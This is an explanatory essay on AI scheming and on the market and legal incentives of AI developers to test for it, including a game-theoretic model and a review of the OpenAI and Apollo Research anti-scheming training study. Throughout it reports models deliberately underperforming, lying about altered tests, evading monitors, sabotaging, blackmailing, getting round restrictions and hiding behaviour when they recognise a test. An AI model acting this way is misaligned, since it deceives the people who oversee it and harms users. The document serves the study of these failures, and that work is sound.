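# Incentives of AI companies to address scheming, and the rules proposed to change them

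## What scheming is and why it is hard to find

Scheming is an AI system's deliberate concealment of aims or actions that its developer did not intend. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in agents built from those models, which can run programs, send messages and work for long periods with little supervision. The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, are also best placed to check whether a model is scheming. Checking takes money and time, while most of the harm from a scheming system might fall on people outside the company, which economists call an externality. So it is unclear whether competing companies will check thoroughly enough if nobody makes them, and whether promises, disclosure rules, audits or lawsuits would change that. The answers depend largely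 on what sort of fault scheming is and how well anybody can detect it.

### Telling scheming from other faults

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he broke scheming into three parts: the system hides something, its goal differs from the one people wanted it to have, and it acts in the world to reach its own goal. Misalignment is the general term for a gap between what a system pursues and what its developer intended. A misaligned system that does not hide this gap is not scheming.

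Suppose a small firm has an AI assistant keep its books. If the assistant misreads a smudged invoice and enters 78 dollars instead of 73, it has made an honest error. If the owner asks for a missing receipt number and the assistant invents a plausible one, that is a hallucination, which happens because training rewarded plausible text and not because the assistant has an aim. If the owner asks it to make the accounts balance and it adds a fictitious entry for the difference so that the check passes, that is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The assistant is scheming if the owner has told it to drop a certain supplier, but it keeps ordering from them because they deliver faster and files the payments under "repairs" so that the owner won't notice.

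Real cases can be hard to classify. Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that report whether each piece works. Hobbhahn described models that deleted the tests or changed them so that they always passed, which is reward hacking. But when users asked whether the model had touched the tests, some models reasoned that they had and that the user should not know, then answered no. Hobbhahn called this deception and "not quite scheming". He reserves "scheming" for a system that deceives strategically, over long periods, in the service of a goal. He said in 2025 that such strong forms of scheming had not yet appeared because the models were not capable enough. Under the broader definition, which covers hidden actions as well as hidden aims, lying about the tests is also scheming.

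The same false sentence can also have different causes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a food supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack the facts and have made up something plausible. It may have the facts but agree with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Shi and colleagues call an output strategic deception only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and selected the misleading output on that basis. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, uses a looser definition, under which a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the system's own, and so to an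 action that benefits the system. Neither definition requires a view on whether machines have intentions in the human sense, but applying either one takes more evidence than the sentence about the supplement.

### Four ways of looking

Much of the published evidence comes from staged scenarios in which testers give a model a reason to conceal something and watch what it does. In one Apollo Research scenario, the model had to answer maths questions and could find out that a good score would lead its developers to remove its mathematical ability. Hobbhahn said that models often reasoned that they knew all ten answers and would get six wrong on purpose. Careful testers also ask the same questions without the threat, because ignorance cannot explain a score that drops only when the threat is present. Such tests can show that a model sometimes behaves this way, but not how often it does so in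 ordinary use. A model that answers all ten questions correctly may not be scheming, or it may have realised that it was being tested.

The maths result was striking because of the models' chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Reading this reasoning is the most direct way to learn why a model did something, but it may not match the computation behind the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint to the right answer. The hint often changed the answer, but the written reasoning mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Some reasoning is also barely readable. Hobbhahn quoted a passage containing the words "we can glean synergy customizing illusions" and asked whether that model had schemed. Developers can also spoil the evidence, because a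 model penalised in training for incriminating thoughts may stop writing them down. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that reading the chain of thought works only if training does not reward or penalise the reasoning itself.

Interpretability research studies a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell one internal state from another using only those numbers. In principle this is the best way to detect a model that hides its scheming, because it does not rely on anything the model writes, but the tools are still unreliable and require access to the model's internals. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that outsiders therefore cannot use them to study closed frontier models.

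In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, studied what models do for real users by searching more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X. They report 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. However, "scheming-related" incidents include open disobedience with no concealment. People post what startles them, and the count would rise as more agents came into use, even if each behaved as before. Users also cannot post deceptions they do not notice. The developers' own logs would be a far better sample, but outsiders do not have them.

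### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently because of it. Li and colleagues measured this awareness by giving twelve models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's closed models the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, since a model that can sort records when asked may never raise the question unprompted. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Summerfield and colleagues had already objected to an earlier study of this kind on the grounds that telling other conversations apart is not the same as knowing one's own situation.

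Developers usually look for unprompted awareness of testing by counting how often a model's chain of thought mentions a test. This count can mislead because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified an evaluation 12.5 per cent of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so counting only those would have wrongly suggested that awareness had fallen.

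Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools could detect when a model thinks it is being evaluated but doesn't say so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated, and to keep the subject out of its reasoning. This gave them a record to check the tools against. They tried ten linear probes and two newer families of tools on the model's activations, and none reliably matched the record. The sign appeared on more than 90 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on almost none of the staged scenarios of agent misconduct. The experiment is therefore more informative about exams than about the scenarios researchers use to look for scheming, although exams ought to be the easy case.

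Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is less clear. In a 2025 training experiment with Apollo Research, OpenAI found that covert behaviour rose when researchers removed thoughts about testing from a model's reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made misconduct more likely in some cases. Donnelly and colleagues, however, cite work on open models in which adding or removing such thoughts had little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a survey in which only five of 25 models showed a "compliance gap" of more than 1 per cent. This gap is the difference between how far a model goes along with requests when it believes it is being observed and when it does not. The effect seems to be real in some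 models and negligible in others, so a developer cannot assume that results from another developer's model apply to its own.

A clean test result is much weaker evidence if a scheming model can usually tell that it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model schemes, and has a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model fails half the time. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 5 per cent. But if a scheming model recognises the test nine times in ten, and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 95 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. In that case the developer has paid for the test and learned almost nothing, but it can publish the same clean result as if the model could not recognise the test.

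### Early scheming, or role-play

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, doubt that the staged tests have found scheming. They compare the field to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't count how often signs occurred together by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

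Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies in the same way on anecdotes, weak controls and invented scenes that push the model towards misconduct. In a well-known example, a model uses an employee's affair to blackmail him, and the researchers who wrote the scene acknowledged that it closed off other ways of reaching the goal. In other tests, the model gets two conflicting instructions and wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running the same conflict over which dessert to recommend, where wavering would not seem sinister. A model that blackmails someone in a test may be playing a role, which may tell us little about its conduct elsewhere. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously, and they do not claim that future models are unlikely to scheme.

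Hobbhahn interprets the evidence as an early form of scheming. He points out that in the maths test nobody gave the model a goal or pressed it to keep its abilities, so its preference for keeping them must have come from training. He grants that such preferences are not yet very coherent. He expects training on longer tasks to make them more coherent, because money, computing power and access help with almost any long task and training will reward a model for seeking these resources.

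The incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected weaken the claim that these behaviours occur only in contrived scenarios. They do not establish the motive, since an agent's lie about a deleted file is as ambiguous as the sentence about the supplement. The motive may matter less to a company deciding how hard to look than it does to a scientist. Hobbhahn mentions a coding agent from the company Replit that wiped a user's live database and then lied about it, and the user's loss was the same whatever the motive for the lie. Motive does matter for forecasting, because role-play should fade as the setting becomes ordinary, while a settled aim would carry over into settings that no tester thought of.

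### A fault that customers cannot see

Buyers discover the faults in most faulty products. If a phone overheats, they leave bad reviews, which gives the maker a reason to fix it. OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides it well. To outsiders, he looks as law-abiding as his honest colleagues, and more effective. If the comparison is right, customers may prefer a scheming model to one that doesn't scheme.

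Scheming is also hard to fix, because training against it may remove it or may teach the model to hide it better, and the two outcomes look the same from the outside. Many other faults lessen as models improve, but OpenAI expects stronger models to be better at scheming.

The developer holds nearly all the evidence that could settle whether a model is scheming: the model itself, its full reasoning, the training records and the logs. Apollo Research had access to the hidden reasoning of two models for its joint project with OpenAI, but only at a limited rate and only while the project lasted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* relied on whatever reasoning text the companies exposed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) ranks the kinds of evidence that a model has recognised a test, and puts plain differences in behaviour first because an auditor can observe them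 without access to the laboratory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for secure access that would let third parties detect and neutralise evaluation awareness.

A model can also cause harm without being sold. Developers use models inside the company before release, or without ever releasing them, which is known as internal deployment. A model with a route to the internet can affect people who never bought anything. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

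Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research and government institutes such as the UK's can test a company's models (third-party evaluation), but they can see only as much as the developer shows them. Legislators can require a company to test its models, publish what it finds, or admit auditors who check whether it follows its own safety rules and the law. Courts decide who pays after harm has occurred, and a claimant will have to prove what the model did and what the company knew largely from the company's own records.

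## A model of why competing developers may test too little

A developer that tests its model for scheming has to wait for the results, and a rival may launch first in the meantime. How strongly this discourages testing depends on how much launching first is worth, how much harm the test would prevent, and who would pay for that harm. The example below uses invented numbers, and real companies may face quite different odds.

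### A worked example

Two developers are racing to sell similar AI systems. The first to reach the market earns 100 and the second earns 20, in any unit of money. Each can test its model thoroughly for scheming or skip the test. An untested model has a 3 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and testing cuts this to 1 per cent. Harm would cost the developer 200 in lost customers, repairs and legal claims, and other people 5,000. If both developers test, or neither does, each has an even chance of coming first. A developer that tests while its rival skips the test comes first 35 per cent of the time.

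If both test, each can expect 60 from sales, the average of 100 and 20. Subtracting 2 for the risk of harm (1 per cent of 200) leaves 58. If neither tests, expected sales are the same but the risk costs 6, which leaves 54. A developer that tests alone can expect only 48 from sales and ends up with 46, while the rival that skipped expects 72 and ends up with 66. The developer's expected earnings are therefore:

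| | The rival tests | The rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests | 58 | 46 |
| The developer skips | 66 | 54 |

A developer gets 8 more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does: 66 instead of 58 if the rival tests, and 54 instead of 46 if it doesn't. So both skip and get 54 each, although each would get 58 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer gains a lead, because the odds are even again once both skip. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome for the whole industry, in which all companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and keep similar positions in the race.

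The table leaves out the 5,000 that other people stand to lose, which is the externality. Each test spares other people an expected loss of 100 but spares the developer only 4. Even a developer with no rivals would therefore test too little, because it would refuse to pay more than 4 for a test worth 104 in total. Two rivals bound by an agreement to test would still agree only on tests that cost each of them less than 4. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop and risk disaster whenever their technology advances beyond society's ability to make it safe. In that model, firms hold back more readily if they count some of society's losses as their own.

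### What would change the choice

A developer that skips testing while its rival tests raises its chance of coming first by 15 percentage points. First place is worth 80 more than second, so skipping adds 12 to its expected sales. Testing reduces its expected loss by 2 per cent of what the harm would cost it, which is 4 when that cost is 200. Testing is therefore worthwhile for the developer only if the harm would cost it more than 600. A court could raise the cost above 600 by making the developer pay more than 8 per cent of the harm to other people, provided the company had the money.

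A fine of more than 8 for skipping would also be enough if inspectors always caught it. If they catch it with probability q, the fine has to exceed 8/q. For example, if they catch one case in ten, the fine has to exceed 80, which is most of what the winner earns.

Faster testing would help even without a penalty. If a developer that tested alone still came first 45 per cent of the time, testing would cost it 4 in expected sales and save it 4 in expected harm, so it would lose nothing overall. Testing would also become barely worthwhile if first place were worth 46 instead of 100. Developers may also misjudge how much first place is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about rivalry between states, argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated. A developer that made this mistake would skip a test that was in its own interest.

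These calculations assume that the test works as well on a scheming model as on any other. If models recognise the test and hide their scheming, it might cut the risk by only one percentage point, from 3 to 2 per cent. Testing would then save the developer 2 instead of 4. The loss needed to make testing worthwhile would double to 1,200, and the fine needed would rise from 8 to 10. Evaluation awareness therefore also weakens a developer's reason to run the test. Better detection methods would strengthen that reason even if no law changed.

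The example leaves out the staff and computing time that testing takes. Including them would make skipping tests more attractive. The example also treats testing as all or nothing, but real developers decide how much to test, and one under pressure may run only a short test.

### Models of the race

Economic models of this kind go back to *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out a version in which each firm's capability determines how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. Precautions slow the firm down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. A firm can improve its odds of winning by cutting its precautions, but this encourages its rivals to cut theirs. The pressure to cut precautions is weaker when differences in capability can be large,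 because a firm then gives up a smaller share of its advantage for the same level of safety. It is also weaker when firms would much rather see a rival win than see a disaster. *Racing to the precipice* calls the lack of this preference enmity.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to this sort of race. Its firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI will be catastrophic but delays its arrival. The paper assumes that firms see enormous value in being first, and that a catastrophe would hit everyone, including the firms that lost the race. In the worked example, by contrast, each developer pays only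 for harm that its own model causes.

In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. A firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win, as Wioletta Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches.

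If a firm expects to suffer a loss whether or not it races, that loss does not affect its decision whether to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect", but argues that well-designed liability could still deter a reckless launch. A developer cannot tell in advance whether a misaligned system would cause an ordinary accident or a catastrophe, and both stem from the same failure. On this argument, a developer that takes more care to avoid paying for an accident would also make a catastrophe less likely.

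Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that the effect of a policy depends on the state of the market:

- Merging firms eases the pressure to spend on speed.
- Limiting resources such as computing power delays AGI, but its effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. In a crowded market a limit makes AGI safer. In a concentrated one it can backfire, because firms with more resources would have spent some of them on safety.
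- A firm that can convincingly bind itself to a slower, safer approach leads its rivals to slow down as well, and every firm may end up better off.
- A public project that puts safety ahead of speed offers a safer route to AGI and makes private firms more cautious.

Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita added that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

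The result on commitment differs most from the worked example. In that example, a developer that promised to test would lose 8 without changing its rival's choice, because the rival gains 8 by skipping tests whatever the developer does. A promise by one company is useful only if its rivals have some reason to respond to it, and no model can settle whether real companies behave that way.

The effect of the number of firms also depends on how the model is set up. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analysed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens the survival of all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger again comes from having at least two competitors, but additional competitors make the players less reckless. Polborn worked on both papers, yet they give opposite answers on whether a fifth or sixth company makes matters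 worse. Regulators should be wary of basing merger policy on either model alone.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) emphasizes firms' trust in each other more than their temptation to continue. In its model, two firms advance their technology until they decide to stop, and each advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high, each would stop if the other did, but neither wants to stop first. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends within a definite limit. If they find out only after a long delay, both may continue until the disaster happens.

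Fudenberg and Koh cite two chief executives who seemed to describe this position in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Companies in this position might need only reliable information about what their rivals are doing, rather than a fine. This information is harder to get about testing than about a halt in development, because tests happen inside the company and a superficial test can produce the same clean report as a thorough one.

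### The incentive not to look

Besides lowering risk, tests produce findings that can hurt the developer. Suppose a developer learns a week before launch that its model hides actions from testers. It has to delay the launch to retrain the model, and it may not be able to tell afterwards whether the retraining worked. If the finding gets out, it brings bad publicity and perhaps calls for new rules. If the model later harms somebody, the finding is evidence in court that the developer knew about the problem. A developer that never looked for the behavior faces none of these problems at launch, and any harm from the model would come later, if at all.

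The worked example can include this effect. Suppose that a test report in the company's files would raise the developer's cost from any later harm from 200 to 600, because it would prove that the company had been warned. A developer that tests then has a 1 per cent chance of losing 600, and one that skips testing has a 3 per cent chance of losing 200. Both have an expected loss of 6, so testing no longer reduces the expected loss but still costs 12, and the advantage of skipping it grows from 8 to 12. If a court instead charged 600 to a developer that had not tested and 200 to one that had, testing would save 16 and cost 12, so the developer would test. The incentive not to test therefore depends heavily on whether the law lowers or raises a developer's liability for not having looked.

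A developer also has reasons unrelated to the courts to test for scheming. A scheming model used inside the company could sabotage its research. Faults are also usually cheaper to fix before thousands of customers depend on the model.

Testing for scheming helps only if the developer acts on the results. A company under enough pressure might release a model it knew was scheming because it believed the model could not yet do serious damage. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to see how much misalignment they can get away with, because the systems are so valuable and the problem is so hard to solve.

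There is little direct evidence that companies avoid looking for problems, and outsiders rarely learn when a company decides not to run a test. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier developers neglect catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The incentive not to look could explain this rushing, but so could ordinary haste.

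### The case that the market rewards honest models

A developer also has strong commercial reasons to build honest models. Businesses buy AI agents to save labour, and an agent that fakes its results saves very little because somebody has to check everything it does. Honesty is worth more to the buyer the longer an agent works without supervision. Hobbhahn said that many programmers noticed some models cheating on unit tests, and a dissatisfied programmer can often switch to a competitor's model the same day. When a Replit agent wiped a user's database, the story spread so widely that the company's chief executive apologised in public.

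A frontier developer that hopes to sell to banks, hospitals and governments has a reputation worth billions of dollars. If one scandal could drive those customers away for years, the worked example sets the developer's own loss far too low. The loss could then plausibly exceed 600, which is six times what the winner earns from the launch, and a developer facing a loss that large would test even if no law required it.

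*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes this case too, despite its concerns about catastrophic risk. It argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. Developers do advertise safety as a feature of their models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. In the worked example, testing would be worthwhile if buyers paid a premium of more than 8 for a tested model, and developers might then compete to be the most trustworthy.

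The premium gives developers a reason to test only if buyers can tell a tested model from an untested one. If the fault is concealed, a developer that skipped the test can make the same claims and charge the same price.

Buyers may struggle to detect even ordinary cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports on tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model examined for cheating broke the rules some of the time. When the institute asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In many cases, their chain of thought contained no reasoning about the cheating. A customer who only asks an agent whether it followed the rules will often get a misleading answer.

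Undetected cheating can even help sales. The institute warns that it can make a model look more capable than it is. A buyer who compares two models by their scores may then choose the one that cheats.

### Gray Swan's comparison

If the market rewards honest models strongly enough, the leading developers should all be selling them. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, allows a rough check because one of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking. The lowest rates in the company's announcement were between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent, all for models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

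According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and its Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's announcement lists GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.2 Astra and gives a slightly different lowest rate, so the two accounts may rest on different versions of the results.

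The low rates suggest that a developer can train most of this behaviour out of a model, at least in scenarios like these. In the UK institute's tests, more capable models did not cheat more or less than others, and the institute likewise concluded that training methods have a large influence. This makes the high rates harder to excuse. Two large companies were selling models that cheated in at least half of the tests, so competition had not forced every developer to fix even a fault that testers can see.

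The comparison does not refute the market argument, however, because it contains no sales figures to show whether customers were leaving the models that cheated. Buyers had little independent data before the tracker appeared, since most public figures came from the developers. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". If the rates for Grok and Gemini fall sharply over the following year, that would be some evidence for his view.

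The ranking also depends on which fault is tested. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, respectively. Google's models were at the top of one list and the bottom of another, although they were not the same models.

Gray Swan has business ties to some of the companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security platform, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The business ties don't show that its findings are wrong, and other researchers can check the underlying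 results, which Gray Swan publishes.

Small differences between models deserve little weight, because 25 scenarios cover few of the ways in which a model might cheat. Anthropic warns that in its own searches for misbehaviour, one model may show a lower rate than another partly because the testers have not found the situation most likely to make it fail. Rates from different tests are not comparable either. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, cheated 14.1 per cent of the time in the UK institute's tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The gap between that figure and Astra's 0.8 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI's models have improved.

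For scheming, the benchmark's main limitation is that it measures cheating a tester can see, not concealed aims. A model would score close to zero if it recognised all 25 scenarios as tests and behaved well, or if it cheated only where no tester could notice. Visible cheating and scheming may still be connected. ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report on the tracker, mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious misalignment. If that holds generally, customers who punish visible cheating also give developers a reason to prevent some of the conditions in which scheming could arise.

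## The anti-scheming experiment of OpenAI and Apollo Research, and what testing costs

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published the results of an attempt to train two models not to scheme. Apollo's staff had access to the models' hidden reasoning for about six months, and their account gives some idea of what a thorough search for scheming requires.

The researchers counted covert actions as a proxy for scheming. OpenAI defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, Hobbhahn (2025) said the scenarios were short, perhaps five to ten steps. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to judge a transcript in which it had deliberately done badly on a test, and it stood to lose by admitting this. It wrote in its reasoning that it had obviously underperformed on purpose but could lie because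 nobody was monitoring its reasoning. It then reported that nothing was wrong. The researchers also found covert actions in OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

### How the training worked

The experiment started from the versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI already offered to customers. The researchers wrote a set of rules, up to a page long, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, to share its reasoning with people, and to refuse a task and report the problem if it cannot follow the rules.

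They taught the model these rules through deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model learns to reason about written principles before it acts. The model first worked through practice tasks with the rules in its prompt. The researchers kept the runs in which it behaved honestly and cited the rules as its reason, and trained it to produce the same reasoning and actions without seeing the rules. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and rewarded only the model's actions to keep its reasoning usable as evidence.

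Each practice task came with a rule that the model had to break to finish. For example, a task might ask for a sales report but forbid the model to open the only file that contains the figures. The right response was to refuse and explain the conflict. A model could have gotten full marks by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that it could finish honestly.

By the end of training, the models took almost no covert actions in the practice tasks. To test whether this carried over to new settings, other researchers independently built 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. These covered behaviours including sabotage, deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), reward hacking and false reports. In these evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent and o4-mini's from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent, a roughly thirtyfold reduction for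 both. Hobbhahn said the training had carried over a little better than he expected.

The researchers counted a case only if an intention to deceive was explicit in the model's reasoning, so they excluded accidents and confusion. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would have roughly doubled every rate, which would have left the relative improvement about the same.

### Why the problem was not solved

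OpenAI described the remaining failures as rare but serious. Sometimes a model ignored the rules it had learned, and sometimes it cited them and lied anyway. In a few cases it made up a rule, reasoning that the first principle required it to lie.

The improvement was also much smaller in a test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI has a set of conversations that represent real traffic, including cases where ChatGPT falsely claims to have fixed a user's code. The training reduced deception in these conversations from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns against comparing this directly with the other results, because it measured deception differently here, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

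Hobbhahn called the experiment the easy case, because nobody had trained the two models to resist. In a harder test, the researchers first trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5 in simulated settings. The anti-scheming training then made sabotage less common, and the sabotage that remained was often open. In one case, the model announced what it was about to do, did it, and then emailed people to tell them. But the researchers still found situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 covertly.

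They also checked whether the effect would last, since developers often keep training a model after its safety training. They trained the improved o4-mini further on programming tasks, using more than 100 times as much computing as the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below where it had started, but it cited the rules less often and in some cases reasoned that finishing the task mattered more than being open. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests after later training, which adds to the cost of testing.

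### Whether the models had learned to recognise the tests

A model could have passed the new tests by becoming more honest or just by recognising that it was being tested. To separate the two explanations, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. When they removed thoughts about being tested and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13 to 24 per cent. When they inserted such thoughts into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell by a quarter, from 24 to 18 per cent.

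The training also made the models mention tests more often. For o3, the rate rose from about 2 per cent of cases to about 5 per cent. Even if all the additional cases would otherwise have involved a covert action, they could explain only about 3 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's rate of covert actions fell. Suspicion of being tested could explain more of the fall, because models do not always write it down.

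Ordinary training increased awareness of being tested much more. OpenAI compared an early and a late version of an internal model from a large reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The early version mentioned being tested in 2 per cent of cases and the late version in 20.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly before Hobbhahn's talk, did so in 54 per cent by Apollo's strictest measure. Hobbhahn said he no longer knew what to make of that model's results. He argued that more realistic tests help for a while, but that more capable models will eventually recognise those too.

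### What newer models show

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the company's tests for misconduct. One test gives a model a warning or an access restriction and checks whether the model tries to get round it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol did so in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. In a simulated research task that Apollo ran, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

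Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned. Mentions of being tested appeared in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples from Astra at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo also had only three days to test the model. An outside organisation had reached much the same conclusion about a Claude model several months earlier, according to Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026).

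Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the test about warnings with similar moments in real programming work. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the runs in which they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent of those in which they thought it tested whether they could resist malicious instructions. The study covers few models and matches test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, a developer cannot correct test results by assuming that models always behave worse in real use.

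Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment as low for its Claude Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such assessments in his newsletter, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. If he is right, a developer can reach the conclusion that suits its launch date even after expensive tests.

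### Whether the reasoning is still readable

The 2025 experiment depended on reading the models' reasoning, which was difficult. The longest transcript was about the length of *Macbeth*, and o3 used odd vocabulary and often left out connecting words. Hobbhahn suspected that training had compressed the sentences by penalising long reasoning. Astra's reasoning is often easier to read, but it is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

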